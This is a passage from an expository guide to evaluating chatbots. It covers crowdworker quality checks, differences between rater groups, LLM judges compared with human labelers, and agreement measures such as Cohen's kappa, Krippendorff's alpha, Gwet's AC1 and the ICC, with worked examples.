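Teams that pay by the task have to assume that some workers will rush. The organizers of ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, threw out the results of their live evaluation because so many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions.

The easiest check is to restrict who can start the task. Xie and Pu required workers to have a good approval record and to be in one of five English-speaking countries. An approval record shows that earlier customers accepted a person's work, but those customers may have wanted something different, such as labels for photographs. A qualification test on the task itself is better evidence. Finch and colleagues used the last of their three practice conversations as such a test and admitted only raters whose labels nearly matched their own. Such a test takes much more work to prepare and may exclude careful people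 who disagree with the researchers.

Attention questions catch people who click without reading. Müller and colleagues added two rows to their questionnaire that told workers which answer to choose, such as "Strongly Agree". Someone who picked randomly from the five answers would get both rows right only 4% of the time. But the rows carried the label "Attention Check", so a worker could skim for them and answer everything else carelessly.

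A planted conversation is harder for workers to recognize as a check. Müller and colleagues had each worker rate nine ordinary conversations and one that was obviously incoherent, and removed anyone who failed to tell the difference.

To check workers' ratings, Xie and Pu added the original human reply to three of each worker's ten conversations. Workers earned a point each time they rated that reply good or okay. The team kept only work that earned at least two of the three points, which left 21,630 of the 24,000 sets of answers.

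This filter is weak. A worker who sorted replies at random would have a two-in-three chance of earning each point, and would earn at least two points 74% of the time. Workers could also see which conversations carried a bonus, so they knew where to be careful. A worker who called everything good would earn every point, although Xie and Pu had a separate rule against giving nearly the same answer throughout.

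Minimum completion times catch workers who finish too quickly to have read the material. Müller and colleagues discarded submissions with unrealistic completion times. Xie and Pu discarded work that took less than five minutes, but only if the worker had also earned fewer than two bonus points. The second condition protects workers who are fast and accurate. A minimum time doesn't catch workers who leave the page open while doing something else.

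A cap on how many tasks each person can do stops a few busy people from dominating the results. Xie and Pu used a program that blocked workers after 50 tasks. With 2,400 tasks in total, they needed at least 48 workers, and nobody could provide more than about 2% of the answers. Finch and colleagues limited each student to 18 conversations. Caps are useful even when everyone is careful, because one person with unusual taste could otherwise shift the score.

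Müller and colleagues removed only 7 of their 124 workers, but single ratings from the rest were unreliable. Their checks could identify workers who were not trying, but even those who make an effort can disagree about whether a conversation went well.

### A chatbot that is bad on purpose

Ji and colleagues designed a stricter check for interactive evaluation. They objected to planting only good conversations because, in their experience, many workers give everything a high score, hoping to pass. They also wanted workers to rate their own conversations, which rules out planting conversations written in advance.

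To solve this, the team had every worker talk to six chatbots in random order, five of them ordinary and one that the team had deliberately ruined. The worker did not know which was which, typed at least ten messages to each chatbot, and then rated it on the team's seven sliders.

To ruin the chatbot, the team had a program pick a random reply from a collection of conversations, regardless of what the worker had typed. The program then replaced a run of words in that reply with the same number of words from another conversation. The number depended on the reply's length, with three words replaced in a reply of eight and five in a reply of 20. When one worker asked "How are you?", the chatbot's answer included "I have broken have a job".

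For each worker, the researchers used a significance test to compare the ratings of the ordinary chatbots with those of the ruined one. A worker who completed one set of six conversations gave 35 ratings to ordinary chatbots and 7 to the ruined one. If the difference was not significant at the 5% level, the researchers dropped all of that worker's ratings. A worker who gave every chatbot 90 would fail the test, and one who moved the sliders at random would usually fail too.

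The team ran the evaluation three times. Workers chose their own topic in two runs, and the team set the topic in the other.

| Run | Workers | Removed | Minutes per conversation, passed | Minutes per conversation, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own topic, first run | 249 | 76 (30.5%) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Own topic, second run | 248 | 109 (44.0%) | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Set topic | 248 | 77 (31.0%) | 6.6 | 6.7 |

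The workers who failed took slightly longer on average than those who passed, so a minimum time requirement would have missed many of them. They also wrote less, with a median of 48 words per conversation compared with 63. They may have been distracted or doing several tasks at once.

Correlations between workers' ratings are good evidence that the check removed mostly noise. When two workers who had passed rated the same set of chatbots, their ratings were usually positively correlated, most often between 0.6 and 0.7. For pairs who had failed, the correlations were spread almost evenly from strongly negative to strongly positive, as they would be if people were answering at random.

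An advantage of this method is that workers don't have to agree with the researchers or with each other. Someone who loves a chatbot that everyone else finds dull can still pass if they notice that the ruined one is worse. However, the check could remove some honest people, since a harsh rater who put all six chatbots near zero would have failed. The ordinary chatbots were weak, and several averaged around 30 out of 100 even among workers who passed.

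The check is also easier to pass with current chatbots, because even a worker who hardly reads the replies would notice the difference between a fluent system and random word fragments. To test whether workers are careful enough to compare two good systems, a team would need a chatbot with subtler faults, such as occasionally forgetting what the worker said.

Ji and colleagues paid $1.50 an hour and removed 44% of their workers, while 6% were removed in a study that paid over £9 an hour. Better pay may well bring better work, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the platforms, tasks and checks were all different. The share Ji and colleagues removed also varied from 31% to 44% without any change in pay.

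### How the group affects the score

Raters who pass every check can still differ in what they expect from a chatbot. In the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, both Amazon employees and ordinary Alexa users rated the entries. Ji and colleagues report that the employees' ratings were 20% lower on average, but that the two groups' overall scores correlated at 0.93, so both groups put the chatbots in nearly the same order. Ji and colleagues caution that the organizers did not publish how many judgments the correlation was based on.

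Finch and colleagues compared groups of raters by the gaps they found between chatbots, because a stricter group can still see the same differences. For example, if crowdworkers give two chatbots 3.0 and 3.5 and students give them 4.0 and 4.5, both groups find a gap of 0.5.

The researchers measured each gap as an effect size. For ratings from 1 to 5, this is the difference between two chatbots' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. They then calculated how far two groups disagree about the gaps:

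D = (|E₁ − F₁| + … + |E_N − F_N|) / N

where E is the effect size for a pair of chatbots according to one group, F is the effect size for the same pair according to the other group, and N is the number of pairs. If D is 0, the groups see exactly the same differences.

The raters came from four groups, all native English speakers: the 46 students who had held the conversations, eight students who only read them, 32 SurgeHQ crowdworkers, and three developers of a different chatbot. For ratings from 1 to 5, D was rarely above 0.2 between any two of the first three groups, but it was above 0.4 for several qualities when the developers were compared with another group. The next table gives the average size of the gap that each group found between two chatbots, which explains this difference.

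| Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | Developers | Crowdworkers | Students who read | Students who chatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Moving the conversation along | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Informativeness | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Consistency | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Developers found much larger differences in grammar and informativeness than the other groups did, perhaps because they know what typically goes wrong, but they hardly differed from those groups on overall quality. A developer may notice flaws that have little effect on whether other people like the conversation. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think of a chatbot, although three people are too few to be sure.

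The students who had held the conversations found the smallest differences in consistency, perhaps because participants overlook lapses that onlookers notice. The researchers also suggest that participants' feelings about the conversation influence their answers, and they recommend having onlookers rate fairly objective qualities such as consistency.

When raters instead picked the better of two conversations, the average gap on overall quality was 0.69 for developers and 0.14 for crowdworkers. These figures use a different effect-size formula, based on the share of comparisons won, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

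The Meena study's two sets of labels for XiaoIce are a smaller test of whether it matters who the raters are. Crowdworkers labeled 1,173 replies, and four Google volunteers relabeled 247 of them. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) was 31% from the crowdworkers' labels and 36% from the volunteers'. Most of the difference was in sensibleness, which was 45% for the crowdworkers and 53% for the volunteers. Specificity was 17% and 19%.

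The two scores cover different sets of replies, so the difference between them doesn't show that the volunteers were more lenient. With only 247 replies, chance alone could move a percentage by about 6 points either way, and probably more, since replies from the same conversation tend to be similar. Comparing both groups' labels on the same 247 replies would have shown whether the volunteers were more lenient. Still, the volunteers worked for the company that was comparing XiaoIce with its own chatbot, and they scored XiaoIce higher than the crowdworkers did, though either score would leave it in last place.

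### Who rated LaMDA

Google sought demographically diverse participants for LaMDA's safety data and offered them an optional survey about themselves. Employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers held the conversations, and crowdworkers judged the replies. All of them were in the United States.

Thoppilan and colleagues caution that their crowdworkers may not fully reflect the people who would use the chatbot. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented, which they attribute to how they recruited. They wrote the safety rules for American society and did not study whether the crowdworkers' disagreements were related to social or cultural differences. They also made only limited efforts to compare crowdworkers' labels with those of experts.

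Even if the pool of raters matches the population perfectly, a chatbot can get a high safety score while regularly offending a minority, because LaMDA's safety label depends on a majority. Suppose a reply offends everyone in a group that makes up 10% of the pool, and nobody else. The reply fails only if at least two of its three raters belong to that group, and the chance of that is 2.8%. For a group that makes up 30% of the pool, the chance is still only 22%.

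### Crowdworkers who use language models

A crowdworker can now paste a conversation into a language model and copy its answer. The HelpSteer3-Preference team banned its raters from using language models, but such a ban is hard to enforce.

The common checks were designed to catch workers who don't read the material, so they can miss workers who use a language model to answer. The model would follow the instruction in an attention question and recognize an incoherent conversation. It could also chat with Ji and colleagues' six chatbots and give the deliberately degraded one a low rating. A time limit might catch workers who paste in answers within seconds, but they could wait before submitting. Caps limit how much one worker can submit, but they don't help if many workers use the same model.

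The main danger of workers copying answers from the same model is that their answers are no longer independent. Suppose five workers each have a 20% chance of labeling a reply wrongly. If they work separately, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all copy a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong just as often as the model. The workers would also agree perfectly, so their labels would look more trustworthy than if they had worked separately.

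If some crowdworkers use a language model to produce their ratings, tests of LLM judges against those ratings also become less trustworthy, because a judge can score well simply by resembling that model.

### LLM judges in place of raters

Many teams now openly use language models as raters, mainly because they cost less. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 label nine of the behaviors from the checklist. Labeling one conversation for one behavior cost about $0.02, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for a crowdworker.

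The test used 1,634 chatbot replies that two crowdworkers had each labeled. The researchers compared ChatGPT's labels with each crowdworker's and averaged the results. They also compared the two crowdworkers' labels with each other, to see how well another person would do. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of labels that match, and F1, which measures how well a judge finds the replies that a crowdworker flagged as faulty. F1 is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how many of the replies the judge flagged were also flagged by the crowdworker, and how many of the replies the crowdworker flagged were also flagged by the judge.

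| Fault | ChatGPT, accuracy | Another person, accuracy | ChatGPT, F1 | Another person, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting facts wrong | 90.3 | 95.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Repeating information | 88.6 | 93.5 | 32.9 | 58.7 |
| Contradicting itself | 83.0 | 93.1 | 20.7 | 44.3 |
| Bringing in irrelevant information | 70.8 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 54.3 |
| Ignoring what the other speaker said | 60.2 | 92.0 | 24.9 | 61.6 |

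Accuracy is misleading here because most faults are rare. Crowdworkers marked only about 100 of the 1,634 replies as self-contradictions, so a judge that never marked any would be about 94% accurate, better than ChatGPT and slightly better than another person. ChatGPT was much worse than a person at finding the faults when measured by F1. It marked 696 replies as ignoring the other speaker, whereas the crowdworkers marked about 170.

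The most common cause of ChatGPT's labeling errors was a poor grasp of everyday life. In one conversation, the chatbot wished a person a wonderful trip when they had no trip planned. ChatGPT called this polite and found nothing wrong with it. The instructions written for crowdworkers also didn't work well for ChatGPT, so the researchers had to rewrite them. Adding the crowdworkers' examples made its labels worse.

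ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer judges do better on some tasks, as o3 did on HumanAgencyBench. But agreement still depends on the task, and it was only moderate in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*

Companies also use LLM judges on a scale that would be hard for human raters to match. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates about 50,000 records from a retailer's chatbots every day. At one minute per record, that would take more than 100 people working eight hours a day.

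The judge in this system sorts each record by what the customer wanted and which products it concerned, and also scores qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and clarity. To check the sorting, four trained people labeled 12,980 records. The best judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.93, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones. A version with 4 billion parameters reached 0.82, but another model with 120 billion reached 0.91, so a larger model was not always better.

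The 0.93 figure covers only the sorting into categories, so it is little evidence of whether the judge can replace people who rate quality. Kumar M and colleagues leave correlating the judge's quality scores with people's for future work. Each record also had only one human label, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed. The team treats the scores as signals for finding problems and recommends that people review uncertain or high-stakes cases.

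Müller and colleagues recommend treating an LLM judge as a single rater whose answers need to be checked and combined with those of other raters. Asking the same model repeatedly can average out random variation, but not a consistent bias such as a preference for long replies. Combining different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

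## Measuring agreement between raters

When several people label the same chatbot reply, researchers can check how often their answers match. The percentage of matches is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because people who answer at random also match some of the time. Researchers therefore use agreement coefficients, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, to compare the matches with what chance would produce.

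### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of matching pairs among all pairs of labels given to the same reply. Five raters form ten pairs. On a yes-or-no question, all ten pairs match if the raters are unanimous, six match if they split four to one, and four match if they split three to two. Raw agreement among five raters therefore can't fall below 40% on such a question.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how common each answer is. Two people who answer yes or no by flipping coins match half the time, while two who each say yes to 90% of replies without reading them match on 82%, because both say yes to 81% and both say no to 1%. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that raw agreement of 80% may be a good sign if about half the answers are yes. But if both raters say yes 90% of the time, 80% is the lowest agreement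 possible.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. The formula is

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. A negative kappa means that the raters match less often than chance would produce.

Suppose Raters A and B decide whether ten replies make sense.

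| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 5 | 2 |
| A says no | 0 | 3 |

Raters A and B agree on eight of the ten replies, so Pₒ is 0.8. A says yes 70% of the time and B says yes 50% of the time. By chance, both would say yes to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of replies and no to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, so Pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The raters' agreement is 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50.

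Cohen's kappa only works for two raters who label the same replies. Crowdworker studies usually have more raters, and different people label different replies. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, allows any number of raters as long as every reply gets the same number of labels. It uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from all the labels together, regardless of who gave them. In the example, 12 of the 20 labels are yes, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.58. With two raters, this version is called Scott's pi.

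The result is lower than Cohen's because A says yes more often than B. Cohen's method allows for that difference when estimating chance agreement, which lowers the estimate and raises kappa slightly. Crowdworkers are meant to be interchangeable, so it makes more sense to let the difference lower the score.

### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient used in the Meena study, starts from disagreement:

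alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The next example has five raters and five replies.

| Reply | Yes | No | Pairs that disagree, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 50 pairs, 14 disagree, so Dₒ is 0.28 and raw agreement is 72%. To find Dₑ, imagine writing all 25 labels on slips of paper, 13 with yes and 12 with no, and drawing two from a hat. The chance that they differ is

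13/25 × 12/24 + 12/25 × 13/24 = 0.52

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.28 / 0.52 = 0.46. The raters disagree a little more than half as often as they would if the labels were unrelated to the replies.

Fleiss' kappa for the same table is 0.44, because it calculates chance agreement as if the first slip were put back before the second was drawn. With thousands of labels, the difference is negligible.

Alpha also works when some labels are missing. If one rater had skipped Reply 5, alpha would be 0.44, calculated from the remaining 24 labels. The calculation excludes any reply with only one label because there is no second label to compare it with.

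For numerical scales, researchers can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They often square the difference between two ratings, so that a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Ordinal alpha instead weights disagreements using only the order of the scale's steps and how often raters chose each one. Cohen's kappa also has a weighted form for this purpose.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. That is slightly wrong, because alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of replies grows. If Raters A and B had labeled 1,000 replies in the same proportions as their ten, alpha would be 0.58 and Cohen's kappa would still be 0.60.

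### Agreement on Meena and XiaoIce

Adiwardana and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each reply in their static tests of Meena. Raw agreement averaged 76% for sensibleness and 66% for specificity across tests of different versions of Meena. Alpha averaged 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 between tests.

Of the ten pairs of raters for each reply, an average of 2.4 disagreed about whether the reply made sense, and 3.4 disagreed about whether it was specific. If one of the five raters had disagreed with the other four on every reply, the average would have been 4, so disagreement about specificity was nearly that high.

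The study also gives both figures for XiaoIce, the Mandarin chatbot. The table adds the agreement expected by chance, calculated here from the published numbers. For example, Meena's sensibleness labels had an observed disagreement of 0.24 and an alpha of 0.42, so the expected disagreement was 0.24 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.41, and chance agreement was 59%.

| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
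| Meena, sensibleness | 76% | 59% | 0.42 |
| Meena, specificity | 66% | 51% | 0.30 |
| XiaoIce, sensibleness | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| XiaoIce, specificity | 81% | 68% | 0.40 |

For XiaoIce, raw agreement was higher on specificity than on sensibleness, but alpha was lower, because crowdworkers labeled most of its replies "not specific". Judging from the agreement figures, about 80% of the individual labels were "not specific". A worker who chose that label every time without reading would therefore have matched another worker's label about 80% of the time, almost as often as the real workers matched each other.

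The published figures imply that when one worker called a XiaoIce reply "not specific", another worker agreed about 88% of the time, but when one worker called a reply "specific", another agreed only about 52% of the time. For sensibleness, agreement was about 77% for both answers. The high raw agreement on specificity therefore comes mostly from the many replies that workers found not specific.

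Alpha alone doesn't show how often raters disagreed. An alpha of 0.40 could come from frequent disagreement on evenly divided labels or from occasional disagreement on labels that fall mostly in one category. A reader who has both alpha and raw agreement can tell these cases apart.

Adiwardana and colleagues treat the lower agreement on Meena's specificity as a sign that the question is more subjective. Agreement may also be lower because a reply marked as not sensible automatically counts as not specific. If raters split three to two on sensibleness, they may also split on specificity, even if all five think the reply is closely tied to the conversation. Complete nonsense raises agreement, because all five raters reject it on both questions.

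### When almost every answer is the same

Modern chatbots make sense so reliably that raters now often give a large majority of replies the same label, which can greatly lower kappa and alpha. Suppose two raters each judge 85% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently. They match on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of replies, regardless of how many replies make sense. If half the replies make sense, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.49. If 95% make sense, chance agreement rises to about 70% and kappa falls to 0.15, even though the raters are just as accurate. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

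An extreme case appears in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI. Two people checked samples of an automated system's output, and kappa was 0.000 in some samples where one of them gave the same answer every time. Kappa is zero in such cases because raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. If one rater always says yes and the other says yes to 98% of items, both figures are 98%.

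The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 for such cases. For yes-or-no labels, it is

AC1 = (Pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of yes answers. Gwet assumes that raters are sure of their answer for some replies and flip a coin for the rest. Only the coin flips can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can see which answers were coin flips, so Gwet estimates their number from the balance of the labels. An even mix of yes and no suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided mix suggests very little. The chance term γ is 0.5 when half the answers are yes, but only 0.18 when 90% are.

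AC1 became more popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both measures to diagnoses of personality disorders. Gwet co-wrote the paper.

Vach and Gerke argue that AC1 can't replace kappa. They show that γ is also the probability that two raters who answer independently will disagree, which makes it a strange benchmark for agreement. As labels become more lopsided, chance agreement rises, but γ falls. AC1 can therefore be high even when raters answer independently. The two people who say yes to 90% of replies without reading them have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each say no to 10% of items but never to the same ones. This is the lowest agreement possible with those percentages, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

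The case of the 85% accurate raters also gives some support to kappa. When 95% of replies make sense, only 23% of one rater's "no" labels are correct, so a developer who used those labels to find bad replies would mostly find good ones. Kappa reflects this problem by falling to 0.15 when the chatbot improves, whereas AC1 rises from 0.49 to 0.63.

The two coefficients give opposite results for XiaoIce. Alpha is higher for sensibleness (0.54) than for specificity (0.40), but AC1, calculated from the same implied shares of yes labels as before, is higher for specificity (about 0.72) than for sensibleness (about 0.54). A team that reported only AC1 would conclude that workers agreed more on specificity.

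Some recent chatbot studies use AC1. Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, used a language model to write questions about opioid addiction as a patient, caregiver or health worker might ask them. Three Prolific workers judged each of 491 questions, including some from real people. AC1 was 0.63 for whether a question sounded human-written and 0.88 for whether someone might plausibly ask a chatbot that question. The researchers chose AC1 because they expected most answers to be positive. Their agreement table doesn't include kappa or raw agreement, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.88 comes from the lopsided labels.

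Reporting several measures is safer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives alpha, Cohen's kappa for each pair of LLM judges, and raw agreement, because the answer to some safety questions is almost always no. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1. Publishing the share of each answer also helps, because readers can then calculate how much agreement chance would produce.

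### Raters who agree on the order but not the score

With numerical ratings, two people can give every conversation a different score and still agree on how the conversations compare. Suppose Rater A gives four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Rater B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their raw agreement is 0%, but they put the conversations in the same order and their ratings have a correlation of 1. B is one point more generous each time, a difference researchers call rater severity or leniency.

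The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between conversations. In the example, the conversations' average scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with a variance of 1.67. The raters' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 0.5. These two sources account for all the variation, so

ICC = 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77

This is the absolute-agreement version, which counts a difference in strictness between raters as error. The consistency version leaves that difference out of the denominator, so its value here is 1.67 / 1.67 = 1. Alpha with squared differences is 0.71, so it also falls when one rater is stricter than another.

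The same difference in severity lowers the absolute-agreement ICC more when the conversations are similar in quality. If A rates them 3, 3, 4 and 4, and B is still one point more generous and rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5, the variance between conversations is only 0.33 and the ICC drops to 0.40.

The appropriate version depends on how the team uses the ratings. If the same people rate every chatbot, the raters' severity raises or lowers all the averages equally, and consistency is enough. If different people rate different conversations, one conversation may get a lower score just because it went to stricter raters, so severity should count as error.

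When a different set of people rates each conversation, researchers can use a one-way intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variance in ratings into variance between conversations and everything else, so it can't show how much of the error comes from some raters being harsher than others. If each person rates several conversations, researchers can use a crossed model, which estimates the effect of each conversation and each rater separately.

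### Reliability of ratings by onlookers

Müller and colleagues compared these methods in their study of onlookers who rated 200 movie recommendation dialogues. The dialogues came from ReDial, a public collection in which both speakers are people. The 117 submissions that passed the quality checks contained 1,053 sets of answers, with four to eight per dialogue.

Workers rated 18 qualities by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The questionnaire, CRS-Que, was designed for people who have used a conversational recommender themselves. It covers practical qualities such as accuracy and usefulness and social ones such as rapport.

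In the crossed model, each rating is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the dialogue, an effect of the rater, and a remainder. The reliability of a single rating is

variance between dialogues / (variance between dialogues + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The table shows the results for some of the questions.

| Quality | One-way ICC | Single rating, crossed model | Ordinal alpha |
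|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Satisfaction | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Usefulness | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Explainability | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Rapport | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Humanness | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The one-way ICC was zero for 17 of the 18 questions. When rater severity was modeled, the reliability of a single rating was between 0.12 and 0.30, so the ratings did contain some information about the dialogues.

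Müller and colleagues' explanation for the zeros is probably incomplete. They say that differences in severity between workers hid the real differences between dialogues until the crossed model separated the two. But their formula for the crossed model still counts the variance between raters as error, so differences in severity lower reliability there too. If different workers rate each dialogue and the assignment is random, the two methods should give similar results, as they did for transparency. Differences in severity also lower ordinal alpha, but alpha was close to the crossed model's figures for every question.

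The study was also large enough to detect weak reliability. The team calculated in advance that 200 dialogues with five raters each would give an 80% chance of detecting an ICC of only 0.06. If the true reliability was between 0.12 and 0.30, the one-way method should not have given an estimate of zero 17 times. The zeros may come from how the software fitted the one-way model. Alpha and the crossed model agree, which makes the range of 0.12 to 0.30 more believable.

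The recommenders in these dialogues were all people, so the figure for humanness may be low simply because they differed little in how human they were. Reliability is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. It is low when those things hardly differ, even if the raters are careful. The same workers might have agreed much more about humanness in a test that mixed good chatbots with obviously mechanical ones.

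### Agreement in another recent study

A second study of recommenders, by Joko and Hasibi, found higher agreement. Their collection, CRSArena-Eval, contains conversations between people and nine chatbots. Its average alpha over seven questions was 0.436. They compare their results with those for AB-ReDial, an earlier set of ratings of ReDial's dialogues between people.

| Question | CRSArena-Eval | AB-ReDial |
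|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a reply | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Interestingness of a reply | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Understanding | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Task completion | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Efficiency | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sparking interest in something new | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Overall impression | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Joko and Hasibi see this as evidence that their labels are higher quality. They did collect the labels carefully. Workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions, rate each reply before rating the whole conversation, and answer hidden test questions whose answers experts had checked. The team removed anyone who matched the experts on less than 30% of these questions.

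But the conversations also differed. The nine chatbots varied widely in quality, whereas every recommender in AB-ReDial was a person. It is easier to agree that a broken chatbot is worse than a decent one than to rank several competent people. This alone would raise alpha, so the comparison can't show how much the quiz and hidden tests helped. To find out, a team would need two groups to rate the same conversations, one with the extra checks and one without.

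In both sets, relevance had the highest agreement. A rater can judge relevance by comparing a suggested movie with what the person asked for, while judging whether a reply makes someone want to continue the conversation depends more on the rater. Workers in the Meena study similarly agreed more about sensibleness than specificity. However, efficiency had low agreement even though its definition was fairly concrete. Raters answered yes or no to whether the assistant suggested items matching the person's interests within the first three interactions. They may have disagreed about whether a suggestion matched or what counted as an interaction.

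### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe agreement with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Most of these labels come from Landis and Koch, who divided the kappa scale into steps of 0.2 in 1977:

- up to 0.20: slight
- 0.21 to 0.40: fair
- 0.41 to 0.60: moderate
- 0.61 to 0.80: substantial
- above 0.80: almost perfect

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions of the kappa scale were arbitrary. They did not base the divisions on how often a given kappa leads to a wrong conclusion.

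The usual thresholds for alpha are stricter and come from content analysis, in which trained people sort texts into categories for social research. Researchers in that field commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Müller and colleagues use another convention for the ICC, in which values below 0.50 are poor, those from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate, and those above 0.75 are good.

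These conventions can lead to very different judgments of the same number. Adiwardana and colleagues describe XiaoIce's alphas of 0.54 and 0.40 as "fairly strong agreement". On Landis and Koch's scale, the first is moderate and the second fair, and a content analyst would normally discard both sets of labels. None of the alphas for Meena, XiaoIce, CRSArena-Eval or Müller and colleagues' dialogues reaches 0.667.

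Fixed thresholds also don't account for the number of possible answers. Suppose again that two raters each choose the right answer 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. If all answers are equally common, kappa is 0.49 with two possible answers, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five. The raters' accuracy stays the same, but their agreement goes from moderate to substantial because they are less likely to match by chance when there are more answers. James reports that other researchers have criticized fixed thresholds as too rigid for subjective tasks, and that some have proposed repeating a study to see what agreement is achievable.

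How much agreement a team needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a team removes a chatbot from a health service because raters labeled one reply dangerous, it needs high agreement on individual replies. A team that wants only the average sensibleness of 1,477 replies can accept much lower agreement, because many of the individual errors cancel out. Adiwardana and colleagues make this argument when they call their agreement reasonable, given that the questions are subjective and the final results are always combined. The argument holds if the errors are mostly random and the raters don't all make the same ones.

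Agreement figures have a margin of error. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with each one, especially for small samples. A p-value is less useful because it tests only whether agreement is better than chance. In a large study, an agreement alpha of 0.05 could be statistically significant but far too low for most purposes.

### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement may be due to careless raters, unclear instructions or real differences of taste. A coefficient can't distinguish these causes, because very different patterns of labels can produce the same value.

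Suppose five people label ten replies, of which five make sense and five don't. In one version, four people label everything correctly and the fifth says yes to every reply. In another, everyone is careful, but each person wrongly accepts a different one of the five bad replies. Both versions have five unanimous replies and five splits of four to one, so raw agreement is 80% and alpha is 0.59. Removing the fifth person in the first version raises alpha to 1, but in the second version alpha stays at 0.59 whichever person the team removes.

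Checking how often each rater agrees with the others can reveal careless work. A rater who agrees with nobody, even on easy replies, is probably not reading them. But a rater who disagrees only about jokes may just have a different sense of humor. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would raise alpha even if the majority were wrong.

Unclear instructions tend to make raters disagree about particular kinds of replies. For example, raters may agree on ordinary answers but split when a chatbot changes the subject, because nobody told them whether that counts as ignoring the question. The team can read the replies with the closest votes, ask raters for their reasons, and test a clearer rule on new replies. Lee and colleagues' experiment with different guidelines is evidence that instructions matter.

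Differences of taste are harder to demonstrate. One way is to ask the same raters again after a few days. If they repeat their own answers but still differ from each other, they probably have stable preferences. If they change their minds, as raters often did in the repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, some of the disagreement is inconsistency. Comparing groups also helps. If raters from one country consistently find a reply rude and raters from another don't, training the raters more is unlikely to remove the disagreement.

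James cautions against treating low agreement as proof of poor data, since some language is ambiguous and people interpret it differently. High agreement can also arise for bad reasons, such as oversimplified instructions or time pressure. Hurried raters, for example, may agree mainly because they all use the same shortcut of favoring longer replies.

For questions of taste, James suggests publishing how the labels were distributed as well as the agreement coefficient. Under LaMDA's majority rule, a reply that three of five raters find interesting counts the same as one that all five find interesting. A team that keeps the individual votes can report the difference and check later whether the two dissenters had anything in common.

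## From individual labels to a score for the system

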